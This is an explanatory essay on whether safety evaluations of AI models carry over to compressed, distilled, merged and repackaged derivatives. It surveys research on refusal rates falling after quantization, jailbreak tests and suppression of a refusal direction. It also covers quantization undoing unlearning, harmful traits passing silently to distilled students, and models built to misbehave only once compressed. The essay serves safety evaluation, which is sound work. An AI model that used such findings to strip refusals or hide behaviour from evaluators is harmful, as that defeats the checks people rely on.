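# Should safety evaluations carry over to compressed and repackaged versions of AI models?

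## What is a derivative of an AI model, and what does a safety evaluation vouch for?

A derivative of an AI model is a model file or service made by compressing, retraining, merging, converting or repackaging an existing model, called its parent. Most derivatives come from open-weight models. Anyone can download, alter and share such a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds. Developers usually run their safety evaluations on the parent, testing what harm it could help cause, how it tends to behave and how well its safeguards hold up. People disagree about how far the results also apply to derivatives.

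Suppose a developer releases a chat model with 8 billion weights and publishes a test report. The developer ran the tests at full precision, which for most such models means 16 bits per weight and a file of about 16 gigabytes. A volunteer downloads the file, compresses each weight to 4 bits and uploads the result, a little over 4 gigabytes, to Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. A company that makes a homework app finds the 4-bit file and ships it, with a link to the developer's report in its documentation. The developer has never run the 4-bit file, and the volunteer checked only that it loads and answers sensibly. The company assumed that one of them had done the safety work. What can the company learn about its own app from the report?

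According to *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (Ferrara, 2026), almost every language model that reaches a broad audience does so in compressed form, and "the compressed build inherits the evaluation" and is rarely rechecked.

### How people make derivatives

Quantization, the volunteer's method, stores each weight with fewer bits. Pruning deletes weights, or whole parts of the network, that seem to contribute little. Distillation instead trains a small model to imitate the outputs of a larger one.

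Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on new data, such as medical dialogues or text in a neglected language. A variant that takes less compute trains a small add-on, called an adapter, and leaves the original weights unchanged. Merging combines the weights of two or more models, in the simplest case by averaging them number by number, and needs no training.

Repackaging covers changes that aren't meant to alter the model itself. A volunteer might convert the weights to GGUF, a file format for running models on ordinary computers. A software tool might supply a different prompt template, the markup that separates the user's message from the rest of the text. A hosting company might run the weights on its own servers, with its own default settings, and sell access to customers who never see the file and may not know its precision. Repackaging often overlaps with compression,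 since most GGUF uploads are also quantized.

A model's parent can be hard to identify. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, count a model as derived only if it inherits another model's weights. By that rule, a small model trained from scratch on a large model's answers has no parent, even though it may have learned from those answers when to refuse requests. The Chinese company DeepSeek made the distilled versions of its reasoning model R1 by training Qwen and Llama models on text from R1, so each version has two sources. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models*, call such influences hidden heritage because developers rarely disclose them in any standard way, which leaves users unable to tell where a model's safety behaviour came from.

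A derivative can have derivatives of its own. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traces family trees for 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. One tree starts from IBM's Granite 3.1 and has 146 derivatives over five generations. Of the 18 made directly from IBM's file, five are fine-tunes and 13 are quantizations. Some lineages on the site run to nearly 40 generations, so the tested model may be many generations removed from the one in use.

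### Rounding six weights to 16 levels

Four bits can distinguish 16 values. For six weights that lie between −0.75 and 0.75, 16 evenly spaced levels can cover the range at intervals of 0.1 (−0.75, −0.65, −0.55 and so on). Quantization replaces each weight with the nearest level and stores only the level's 4-bit code.

| Original weight | Nearest level | Stored code | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 | −0.75 | 0000 | 0 |
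| −0.42 | −0.45 | 0011 | −0.03 |
| −0.03 | −0.05 | 0111 | −0.02 |
| 0.08 | 0.05 | 1000 | −0.03 |
| 0.31 | 0.35 | 1011 | +0.04 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 1111 | 0 |

Rounding changes each weight by at most half a step, or 0.05. That can still be a large change for a small weight. For example, −0.03 has become −0.05, which is two thirds larger in magnitude. A unit in the network multiplies each weight by an incoming signal and adds up the products. If all six signals equal 1, rounding moves the total from −0.06 to −0.10, because the errors partly cancel. If the signal on the 0.31 weight is −1 instead, the errors add up and the total moves from −0.68 to −0.80. The signals depend on the prompt, so the same rounding can have no noticeable effect on one request and change which word the model chooses next on another.

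One large weight increases the worst rounding error. If the top weight were 3 instead of 0.75, the 16 levels would have to span 3.75, so the step would grow to 0.25 and the worst error to 0.125. Practical methods therefore round weights in small blocks, each with its own scale. Two common methods, GPTQ and AWQ, also run sample text through the model to find where precision matters most. Ferrara points out that people choose this text to preserve the model's abilities, and that it carries no information about bias.

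### What a safety evaluation measures

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could give someone real help with a biological or chemical weapon or a cyberattack, or could copy itself and keep running without human help. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, want such tests to dominate decisions about who may have access to the strongest models. A reassuring result is a claim about the most the model can do, based on evaluators trying hard to get dangerous performance out of it and falling short. Rounding the weights is not expected to raise that limit, so a finding that the parent model cannot do something is fair evidence that a 4-bit copy cannot do it either. It is much weaker evidence about a copy that someone has fine-tuned on laboratory protocols.

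Behavioural tests measure how often a model does something in response to a fixed set of prompts. In *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, Kadadekar (2026) ran a typical battery of these tests on 51 versions of six small models. The tests measured how often each version refused harmful requests (the refusal rate), repeated common falsehoods, and picked the stereotyped answer to questions about social groups. They also measured how much more readily each version complied when a harmful request was disguised. Another AI model labelled each answer, for example as refusal or compliance. When Kadadekar had a different model relabel 11,470 of the items, the two judges agreed on 89.9%, so about one label in ten depended on the judge.

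Results also depend on the form of the question. Most standard behavioural tests use short exchanges in which the model either refuses or picks an option. Ferrara asked open questions instead. In one, a landlord wants advice about tenants who are behind on rent, some of them students and some middle-aged. The test is whether the model generalizes about either group without being asked to. Compressed models that passed the short tests still made such generalizations fairly often, so good results on bias mean little unless the reader knows what kind of test produced them.

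Testers attack a model to test its safeguards, which may be refusal trained into the weights, or a filter or monitoring system that the developer has built around the model. They rephrase forbidden requests, wrap them in role play or build up to them over several turns. Anyone who holds the weights of an open-weight model can also retrain it, and Toh and Jain call whether safeguards survive hostile fine-tuning "the test that matters for any open-weight release". A safeguard result concerns the worst case, which makes it hard to carry over to a derivative. An attack that failed on the original can work on the derivative even if the average result is unchanged.

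Each of these results applies to a particular file run with particular settings, including the prompt template, the standing instructions placed before the user's message, how randomly the model chooses words, the language, and whether the model reasons before it answers. Reasoning first roughly halved the volunteered stereotypes in some of Ferrara's model families and had no effect in others. The developer's filters run on the developer's servers, so a downloaded file comes without them. The company behind the homework app therefore has the trained refusals, in rounded form and under its own instructions, but none of the outer safeguards unless it adds some.

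Developers' documents often don't give readers enough information to reconstruct what was tested. Chae and colleagues examined the model cards, the descriptive pages that accompany models, of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face in January 2026. All but two models had a card, and 75.2% had safety-specific fields. Many of those fields gave general warnings that the model might produce harmful content, but didn't describe a test procedure or report any observed failures. Ferrara found that precision labels routinely understate how far a build has been compressed.

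### How many derivatives there are

In *Learning From the Best*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted 2,669,500 public model repositories on Hugging Face on 28 February 2026. By August there were 2.96 million, as reported in the AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), which summarizes the site's own mid-year report. According to a passage of that report quoted by Constellation Research, 151,448 of these were built on Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and people added 180 to 210 more Qwen derivatives a day through the first seven months of the year. Google's models had 82,506 derivatives.

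Nobody knows exactly how many of the models on Hugging Face are quantized, because the site has no single marker for it. Wu and colleagues estimated the share by searching names and tags for terms such as "gguf" and "4bit" in a sample of 66,909 older and larger models with at least two likes from users. They found that 14.7% of the most-liked tenth were quantized, compared with 31.1% of the bottom four fifths, or about 29% of the two groups combined. They suggest the gap arises because quantized releases often serve as working copies of models people already know, so users download the copy but like the original. According to Hugging Face's chief executive, there were 176,000 files in the GGUF format alone in May 2026, with about 9,700 new ones in April (Delangue, 2026).

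Downloads are a better guide to what people use. In a study of the most popular models, Longpre and colleagues found that quantized models accounted for 1.1% of downloads in 2023, 3.8% in 2024 and 12.2% in 2025. Three groups that mainly repackage other people's models, lmstudio-community, comfy and mlx-community, together accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. The original developers publish few of these versions themselves. The AI Wire reports that Qwen published only 54 of the 28,531 GGUF conversions of its models.

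The number of derivatives depends heavily on what counts as a new model. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) leave GGUF conversions and similar re-uploads out of their derivative counts because these would inflate a measure of how much people build on each model. That is sensible for their purpose, but it excludes the files that matter for the safety question, including the one in the homework app.

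### Three answers

One answer is that the derivative inherits the evaluation, because the 4-bit file is the same model stored in less space. The volunteer used no new training data and set no new objective, so nothing has trained the model to behave differently. If its answers are still good, there is no particular reason to suspect its refusals. Ferrara describes this as the field's working habit. On this view, the company may rely on the developer's report when it ships the 4-bit version.

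Others hold that every derivative needs its own testing. The model card template that Chae and colleagues propose would have developers state that safety properties apply only to the release and version described and do not transfer automatically, and that distillation, merging or retraining calls for a new evaluation. Toh and Jain extend the point to quantization and to models set up to act as agents, arguing that an evaluation covers one specific artifact and that what people deploy differs more from it with each generation. Under this rule, the company would have to run the whole set of tests on the 4-bit file. Doing this for every derivative sounds hopeless when about 200 new ones of Qwen appear each day, but the load is lighter than the totals suggest because, by the AI Wire's figures, 1.5% of repositories, about 44,000, receive 99.2% of all downloads.

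The remaining answer is that a derivative inherits the evaluation only after a check in proportion to the change. Ferrara wants evaluators to record the precision and configuration they tested, and wants quantized builds to be tested again for bias in open-ended answers, which the standard checks miss. Kadadekar argues that good general quality never removes the need for direct safety tests, but offers a low-effort screen for deciding which versions need them most urgently. The screen compares refusals before and after compression, looking at whether the model still opens with its stock phrases and how long the refusals run. It put 23 of 45 compressed versions in a low-risk group and flagged for full testing all ten whose refusal rate had dropped sharply while their quality scores held steady. Kadadekar tuned the screen on those same 45 versions, so it would have to be tuned again for other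 models or software. Drug regulators have taken a similar approach for decades. They let a generic rely on the original's trials once its maker has shown bioequivalence, meaning that the two products deliver the active ingredient to the body at closely similar rates and amounts. For the homework app, a proportionate check might mean deciding how large a difference would be too large, then running the same refusal prompts and open questions through the 16-bit and 4-bit files and comparing the answers.

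## Does compression change how safely a model behaves?

Compression sometimes changes how safely a model behaves, and ordinary quality checks can miss the change. In experiments so far, quantizing to 8 bits has had little effect on how often models refuse harmful requests. At 4 bits, the results range from no change to the loss of most refusals, depending on the model, the method and the particular file. Pruning and distillation usually change a model more, and their effects on safety are harder to predict.

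### GGUF, AWQ and GPTQ

Most of the quantization experiments use one or more of three kinds of file. One is GGUF, a container that can hold weights at many precisions. Its common versions have names such as Q8_0, Q5_K_M and Q4_K_M, where the digit is the approximate number of bits per weight. The software that makes them, llama.cpp, can keep sensitive parts of the network at higher precision, and its basic method needs no sample text.

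AWQ (activation-aware weight quantization) uses its sample text to find which incoming signals are strong, then rescales the weights that receive them so that rounding does less damage. GPTQ rounds the weights a few at a time and, after each step, adjusts the remaining weights to cancel some of the error. Both usually produce 4-bit files, so two 4-bit versions of the same model can have quite different errors.

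### Refusal can fall while quality holds

Kadadekar asked whether a developer who checked only the quality of a compressed model would notice a loss of safety. The experiment covered 51 versions of models with roughly 1 to 7 billion weights: six baselines, 34 quantized GGUF files and 11 versions that used AWQ or GPTQ. Kadadekar tested each version on 735 quality prompts, including summaries, questions and coding tasks, and 468 safety prompts. A version counted as a hidden danger if its quality score stayed within 2 points of the baseline, or improved, while its refusal rate fell by at least 10 points.

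Nine versions met that definition. The quality score measures how closely a model's answers match the meaning of reference answers. Both changes are in percentage points.

| Model | Format | Change in quality | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
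| Llama 3.2 3B | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | GGUF, 3-bit | +1.0 | −13.6 |
| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | GGUF, 2-bit | +2.4 | −12.3 |

Seven of the nine came from the 11 AWQ and GPTQ versions. Two more of those 11, both made from Qwen 2.5 1.5B, lost quality and safety together, so a quality check would have caught them. The GGUF files did much better. At 5 bits or more, no file's refusal rate changed by more than 2.8 points on the AI judge's labels. The same was true of the Q4_K_M files, although Kadadekar rejected one of the six after further checks. At 2 bits, the largest change was 16 points.

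Kadadekar also paired each quality measure with each safety measure to look for a general relationship. In all 36 pairs, the two measures rose and fell together in some models and moved in opposite directions in others. A developer therefore couldn't use these data to set a rule such as "if quality falls by less than 2 points, skip the safety tests".

The contrast between formats is less certain. Kadadekar ran the GGUF files in one program and the AWQ and GPTQ files in two others, so some of the gap may come from the software. The 8-point quality gains for Llama 3.2 1B also look odd, since rounding discards information and shouldn't improve answers. But a user gets the file and the software together, so a drop in refusals matters whether the file or the software caused it.

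Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) found a similar gap between quality and safety in *UNICOMP*, a wider comparison that also covers pruning and distillation. They compressed Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B by several methods, 17 combinations in all, and scored each result against the original model, with 100 meaning no loss. Their safety score combines how well a model resists jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusal), refuses plainly harmful requests, and answers harmless requests that sound alarming.

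| Parent | Compression | Knowledge | Reasoning | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | AWQ, 4-bit | 99.8 | 87.4 | 98.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPTQ, 4-bit | 99.9 | 81.2 | 84.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Wanda, half the weights pruned | 83.7 | 40.2 | 100.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Minitron-Width, distilled | 95.1 | 61.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | AWQ, 4-bit | 99.0 | 95.4 | 93.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | GPTQ, 4-bit | 99.1 | 99.1 | 86.8 |
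| Qwen 2.5 7B | Wanda, half the weights pruned | 90.4 | 79.2 | 76.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Low-Rank Clone, distilled | 91.9 | 57.3 | 71.9 |

Pruning with a method called Wanda left Llama's safety score intact but cut Qwen's by almost a quarter. Wanda scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical strength of the signal it receives, then deletes the lowest-scoring weights. A weight of 0.08 on a signal of strength 10 scores 0.8, so it outranks a weight of 0.31 on a signal of strength 2, which scores 0.62.

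Across the 17 combinations, the rank correlation between retained performance and retained safety was −0.04 (1 means the rankings match exactly, 0 that they are unrelated). Fairness and privacy showed no significant correlation with performance either, while truthfulness, robustness and ethics had correlations with it between 0.73 and 0.90. Seventeen combinations are too few to rule out a moderate link between performance and safety. But the GPTQ copy of Llama kept 99.9% of its parent's knowledge score and 84.4% of its safety score, which shows that retained knowledge can't stand in for retained safety.

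A compressed model can also score high on safety because compression has damaged its abilities. When von Rad and colleagues pruned Llama with a stricter version of Wanda that removes two of every four weights, the model kept only 61% of its knowledge score and 31% of its reasoning score, yet 96% of its safety score. A model that struggles to follow instructions may also struggle to give useful answers to harmful requests.

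### What a distilled student inherits

The distilled models that von Rad and colleagues tested kept most of the measured safety of the original models, but lost more of it than the AWQ copies did. NVIDIA made the two distilled Minitron models by cutting Llama 3.1 8B to about half its size and training what remained to imitate the original. They scored 84 and 86 on safety, but their privacy scores, which cover the handling and leaking of personal information, fell to 70 and 62.

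Low-Rank Clone, made from Qwen 2.5 7B with a gentler form of pruning and about a tenth as much training text, scored 72 on safety and 124 on fairness, much worse than its parent on the first and better on the second. A likely reason for such uneven results is that a student learns only from the examples it imitates. If those include few harmful requests, it gets little practice at refusing them.

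All three students began as cut-down versions of their parents, so some refusal behaviour may have remained in the weights. These scores are a poor guide to models such as DeepSeek's R1 distillations, which began as separate Qwen and Llama models. Most of those had no chat or refusal training, so any refusal in their distilled versions probably comes from R1's answers. The largest began as a Llama chat model that already had refusal training, and training on R1's answers could strengthen or weaken its refusals.

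A student can also pick up traits that nobody meant to pass on. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues made a teacher model favour owls, had it write sequences of numbers, and trained a student on those numbers. The student came to favour owls too. Harmful tendencies passed from teacher to student in the same way, even after the researchers had filtered the training data. They didn't see the effect when teacher and student started from different base models. A developer who distils a model into a smaller one derived from the same base therefore can't rely on reading the training text to predict what the student will learn.

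### The case that mild compression is harmless

A larger experiment makes Kadadekar's results look less alarming. In *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment*, Prasad and Pal (2026) tested nine chat models at 16, 8 and 4 bits and at six temperatures, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each word. Six AI judges labelled about 322,000 answers. Quantizing to 4 bits left the attack success rate unchanged or lowered it for seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3 3B, the weakest model at full precision, whose rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%. The 4-bit files used AWQ, the format behind several of Kadadekar's worst results, so AWQ doesn't damage refusal in general.

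Temperature was the larger risk. In vulnerable models, higher temperatures made refusals much less consistent, sometimes with little change in the average. Quantization and temperature didn't usually worsen each other's effects. Lower temperatures aren't always safer, though. In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected 49 answers to each request under different sampling settings. In one example, lowering the temperature from 0.9 to 0.7 was enough to get past the model's refusal. Comparing the parent and copy at one temperature may therefore miss differences that appear at another.

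Results from larger models also support the view that compression is harmless. *QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) found that Qwen3.6 27B refused 97.9% of directly harmful requests at full precision and 97.7% when compressed to about one bit per weight. Its score for avoiding stereotyped answers to multiple-choice questions stayed at about 97%.

Ferrara's explanation starts from how strongly a model prefers one answer over another. Suppose a model scores refusal above compliance by a margin *m*, and rounding shifts this margin up or down by a typical amount σ. If the shifts follow a bell curve centred on zero, rounding reverses the decision with probability Φ(−*m*/σ), where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. Removing each bit of precision doubles σ.

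If σ is 0.25 at 4 bits, it is 1 at 2 bits. A refusal with a lead of 1 would then flip about once in 30,000 cases at 4 bits and 16% of the time at 2 bits. A refusal with a lead of 0.25 would flip 16% of the time at 4 bits and 40% of the time at 2 bits. Developers train models to refuse overtly harmful requests, which should give those refusals a wide lead. A model with weaker safety training, which SmolLM3 3B appears to have, would have more refusals with narrow leads.

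### Two 4-bit copies can change in opposite directions

Ferrara's formula treats rounding error as random noise. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested that assumption on three chat models of 3 to 4 billion weights. In one test, Kaya supplied the first few words of a compliant reply to each of 562 harmful requests and let the model continue. In the other, the models wrote their entire replies to 400 jailbreak prompts.

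The 4-bit copy of Qwen 2.5 3B continued into harmful content in 24.2% of the forced replies, compared with 18.0% for its parent. The 4-bit copy of Llama 3.2 3B complied with fewer jailbreak prompts than its parent, 34.8% compared with 45.0%. But its refusal rate on harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak also rose by 5.7 percentage points, so it isn't safer overall. Each of these models changed significantly in only one of the two tests, and Qwen3 4B changed significantly in neither. No 8-bit copy showed a significant change after Kaya corrected for the number of tests.

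Kaya then built fake compressed models to test whether the size of the rounding errors mattered or their pattern. The six weights rounded to 16 levels in the previous section had errors of 0, −0.03, −0.02, −0.03, +0.04 and 0. Shuffling these errors among the weights, or reversing their signs, changes the pattern but keeps the total size the same. If only the size affected refusal, the fake models would behave like the real 4-bit copy.

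Individual fake versions with shuffled errors or random noise moved the models by up to several points in either direction, but the average change was +0.4 points for Qwen and −1.1 for Llama. Versions with mirror-image errors appeared to push each model the opposite way from real rounding, and scaling the real error up or down changed its effect roughly in proportion. So the direction of each change depended on the specific errors in the file.

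With half the normal rounding error, Llama's rate of complying with jailbreak prompts had already fallen by 5.8 points, while its ability to predict ordinary text had barely changed. Many developers check compressed models by measuring that ability, and this copy would probably have passed.

The compression method also mattered. Kaya's AWQ copy of Qwen showed much the same change as the default 4-bit copy, but the AWQ copy of Llama didn't, and the Q4_K_M files changed neither model's rate significantly. Kadadekar also tested Llama 3.2 3B and found that the AWQ and GPTQ copies refused over 20 points less often than the baseline. In Kaya's tests, the AWQ copy hardly changed, and the GPTQ copy complied with jailbreak prompts 5.2 points less often. The two researchers used different prompts and software, so neither result refutes the other. But a safety result for one "Llama 3.2 3B in AWQ" file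 may not hold for another with the same label.

If the volunteer's file for the homework app is a Q4_K_M, this evidence is fairly reassuring, since that format rarely changed refusal much in either experiment. It doesn't replace testing the file, because nothing Kaya measured could predict which copies would change.

### Did stereotyping rise from 24% to 27%?

Ferrara's measurements support a weaker claim than the paper's statement that increased bias is the principal side effect of quantization. In the main test, compressed versions of Qwen3.6 27B answered open questions in eight languages, and a judge checked the answers for unprompted stereotypes. A second test used a different set of questions. The table gives the share of stereotyped answers at three measured precisions when the model answered without reasoning first.

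| Test and judge | 5.2 bits | 2.8 bits | 1.1 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, outside judge | 23.8% | 26.7% | 26.6% |
| Main test, judge from the Qwen family | 4.2% | 5.3% | 7.8% |
| Second test, outside judge | 13.5% | 23.0% | not comparable |

On the main test, the outside judge recorded a rise of 2.9 points as precision fell from about 5 bits to 3, then no further rise down to about one bit. Ferrara describes the pattern as roughly flat. The test has no figure for the full-precision parent, which may have produced unprompted stereotypes just as often, so it can't show that compression caused any of them.

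The judge from the Qwen family recorded a steadier rise, but this is weak evidence for an increase. In a smaller check, its labels were uncorrelated with those of two outside judges, which agreed with each other on 85% of items.

The second test offers better evidence. With about 960 answers per version, a rise from 13.5% to 23.0% is too large to be explained by random variation in the sampled answers. It suggests that going from about 5 bits to fewer than 3 can make a model noticeably more prone to stereotypes, but it provides little evidence about the more common step from 16 bits to 4. Ferrara compared 8-bit and 2-bit versions of models from five other families and found no change in any family that could be distinguished from chance.

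Other researchers have found mixed effects on bias. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues, in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models*, ran 13 benchmarks and found slightly more stereotyping but less toxic language in some cases. Rath and Maliakkal (2026), in *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, found a stronger effect at 3 bits, where compressed models gave stereotyped answers to between 6% and 21% of the questions that the original models had answered without bias. At that precision, Mistral 7B chose the stereotyped option more often than random guessing would, while Qwen 2.5 stayed well below that level.

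An unchanged average can also hide changes in individual answers, a problem known as churn. *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) covers 50 quantized models and 13 bias datasets. Up to 21% of answers switched between biased and unbiased with no change in the overall score. Uncertain answers were 3 to 11 times as likely to switch as confident ones, which fits Ferrara's idea that close decisions flip first.

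### Does an intact refusal direction mean intact refusal?

Researchers have tried to find a sign inside the model that would show whether refusal has survived compression. As a model reads a prompt, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can average these over many harmful prompts, average them again over harmless prompts, and subtract the second average from the first:

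*r* = average activations on harmful prompts − average activations on harmless prompts

The result, *r*, is the refusal direction. In many chat models, suppressing it makes the model comply with harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Cosine similarity measures how closely the direction in a compressed model matches the one in its parent. A value of 1 means they point the same way, and 0 means they are unrelated.

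Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared quantized and pruned versions of Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. Similarity to the parent model was at least 0.99 for every quantized model and between 0.34 and 0.90 for the pruned ones. They concluded that quantized models are safer than pruned ones because quantization preserves the parent's way of refusing.

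Their pruning results suggest that the parent model's refusal direction affects refusal in pruned models. After they deleted the smallest half of Llama 2's weights, direct harmful requests succeeded 60% of the time, up from 16%. Strengthening the parent's refusal direction in one layer of each pruned model lowered most of the attack success rates, one of them by 41% of its earlier value.

But the size of the shift did not reliably predict the damage to safety. Chhabra and Khalili pruned each model with Wanda twice, once using safety-related sample text and once using general instructions. Pruning with the safety-related text moved the refusal direction further from the parent's in both models, yet attacks generally succeeded less often. With adversarial suffixes, strings of text added to a prompt to defeat refusal, attacks on Llama 2 succeeded 13% of the time after pruning with safety text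 and 24% after pruning with general instructions. Their table of attack results also omits the quantized models, which they claimed were safer based on earlier studies.

Kadadekar's results are harder to reconcile with that explanation. The refusal direction had a similarity above 0.97 to the parent's in every AWQ and GPTQ copy examined, including those whose refusal rates fell by more than 60 points. Keeping the direction nearly unchanged is therefore not enough to ensure that a compressed model still refuses as often as its parent.

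One possible reason is that a direction doesn't show how far a given prompt moves the model along it. Kaya measured that distance and found that, in the forced-reply test, harmful requests moved the 4-bit copy of Qwen less far towards refusal than they moved its parent, which is consistent with the copy's greater compliance. But some other altered versions showed almost as large a drop without becoming more compliant, so the distance wasn't a reliable warning sign either.

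According to *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, refusal is concentrated in some models and spread out in others, depending on the training that turned them into assistants. If so, a single direction would describe refusal better in some models than in others. For now, none of these internal measurements can replace asking the compressed model harmful questions and reading its answers.

### Larger models, other languages and human judges

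Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion weights or fewer, far smaller than the strongest open-weight models. Von Rad and colleagues compressed models with up to 70 billion weights and found that larger ones generally lost less ability, but they didn't measure safety at that size.

Some evidence from larger models concerns a different kind of compression. While a model writes, it keeps intermediate results from the conversation in a working memory called the key–value cache. A company that hosts a model can quantize this cache without changing the weights, so a customer who compared the weights with the developer's original would see no difference. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou tested eleven models of 3.8 to 72 billion weights on 1,894 prompts in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*. Mistral 7B lost 15.2% of its refusals, while a standard measure of text prediction worsened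 by only 3%. The precision at which refusals began to collapse differed by as much as four bits between model families, and they found no setting that was safe for all of them.

Testing only in English may understate how much compression harms safety. Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto (2026), in *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection*, included harmful requests in Korean and Arabic as well as English and found the worst damage outside English. Kadadekar's tests were all in English. They also gave each model only a single message, so they can't show whether a compressed model resists as well as its parent when a user works towards a harmful request over several turns.

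Relying on AI judges adds further uncertainty. Von Rad and colleagues checked their two automated judges against people on 200 answers and found agreement of 97% and 91%. Kaya's check, which used 800 hand-labelled replies, was less reassuring. For Qwen 2.5 3B, the AI judge had marked 21.1% of the forced replies as harmful, while Kaya marked 38.3%. In many of the disputed replies, the model had begun to comply just before reaching the length limit. 4-bit compression raised harmful replies by 6.2 points by the judge's count and by 19.4 points by Kaya's, about three times as much, with a margin of error from 6 to 33 points on Kaya's figure.

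### Knowledge that a developer tried to remove

If an evaluation finds that a model lacks a dangerous capability, a quantized copy usually lacks it too. An exception is a model that has been through unlearning, which is extra training meant to remove particular knowledge, such as copyrighted text or information useful for building weapons. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, cited by Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, reports that quantizing a model after unlearning can bring the knowledge back.

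Rounding explains how this can happen. Developers try to keep unlearning from harming a model's other abilities, so they often change the weights only slightly. With levels 0.1 apart, as in the earlier example, a weight of −0.42 rounds to −0.45. If unlearning has moved that weight to −0.46, it still rounds to −0.45, so the change is lost in the 4-bit file. When this happens to enough weights, the compressed copy ends up closer to the model before unlearning than to the one the developer tested. A developer who relies on unlearning for a safety claim therefore needs to repeat the capability tests on the compressed file.

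Egashira and colleagues showed in 2024 that someone can also build a model that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only after compression.

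## What changes when a model is repackaged, merged or lightly retrained?

Repackaging leaves a model's weights unchanged, but it can still change the model's answers, which also depend on the prompt template, the settings and the software that runs the model. Merging and retraining change the weights themselves. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025) sorts changes by whether they can alter a model's behaviour. Its authors wrote it as outside experts for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, and it doesn't state the Commission's position.

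| What changes | Examples | Effect according to the JRC study |
|---|---|---|
| Storage and computation | File format, chips, batch size, faster algorithms | Can't substantially change behaviour, as long as the outputs are identical |
| How people use the model | Prompting, tools, sampling method | May improve results on some tasks, but doesn't modify the model |
| The weights | Fine-tuning, unlearning, pruning, quantization | Can change behaviour and performance |

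The study doesn't mention merging, but it describes its list of weight changes as incomplete. A merged model has new weights, so it belongs in the last row. The claim in the first row is true almost by definition, since identical outputs mean identical behaviour. But on real servers the outputs often differ, even when the change is to batch size, one of the study's own examples.

### Batch size and refusals

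A batch is a group of requests that a server processes together, and its size depends on how busy the service is. Batch size can affect a model's answers because computers round after each addition, so the order of a sum matters. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. From left to right, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. Starting with the two small numbers gives 0.8, and adding 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101. Software often splits long sums differently for different batch sizes. The resulting errors are tiny, but occasionally one changes which of two nearly tied words the model picks, and the rest of the answer can then differ too.

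*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, identifies varying load, and therefore varying batch size, as the main reason hosted models give different answers to the same request (quoted in Willison, 2025). In one of the company's tests, 1,000 identical requests to Qwen3 235B at temperature 0 produced 80 different answers, according to tianpan.co's *Temperature Zero Is Not Determinism* (2026). With software that adds numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were the same.

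*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether batch size affects refusals. On three small models, automatic labels changed for 0.51% of the safety tests and 0.14% of the capability tests. A manual review of 63 changed answers found only 17 real changes in behaviour, and many of the others were refusals in different words. After this correction, the rate of real changes was about 0.16%.

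In a wider test of 15 models, the rate ranged from zero to 2.39%. Changes from compliance to refusal outnumbered the reverse by 159 to 81. Kadadekar also reran 55 cases whose labels had changed before, and 22 changed again in standard software, while none did in software whose output doesn't depend on batch size. A host can therefore meet the JRC study's condition, but only with software built for the purpose. With other software, batch size is a small safety risk for most models, and a developer would have to measure its effect to know which models are more fragile.

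The software that serves a model can also change its precision without changing the file. Ferrara points out that two identical files may run differently because this software can multiply numbers in either 16-bit or 4-bit form.

### What else is in the package

A chat model only continues text, so the prompt template has to mark where the user's message ends and the assistant's reply begins. Developers use this format when they train the model to refuse harmful requests, so a faulty template can give the model input that its safety training didn't cover.

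vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes how much a small fault can matter. The author ran Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in vLLM, a program for serving models. The test had about 4,000 requests, many of which called for the model to use a tool. On Moonshot's own service, the model made 1,286 valid tool calls. In vLLM, it made 218.

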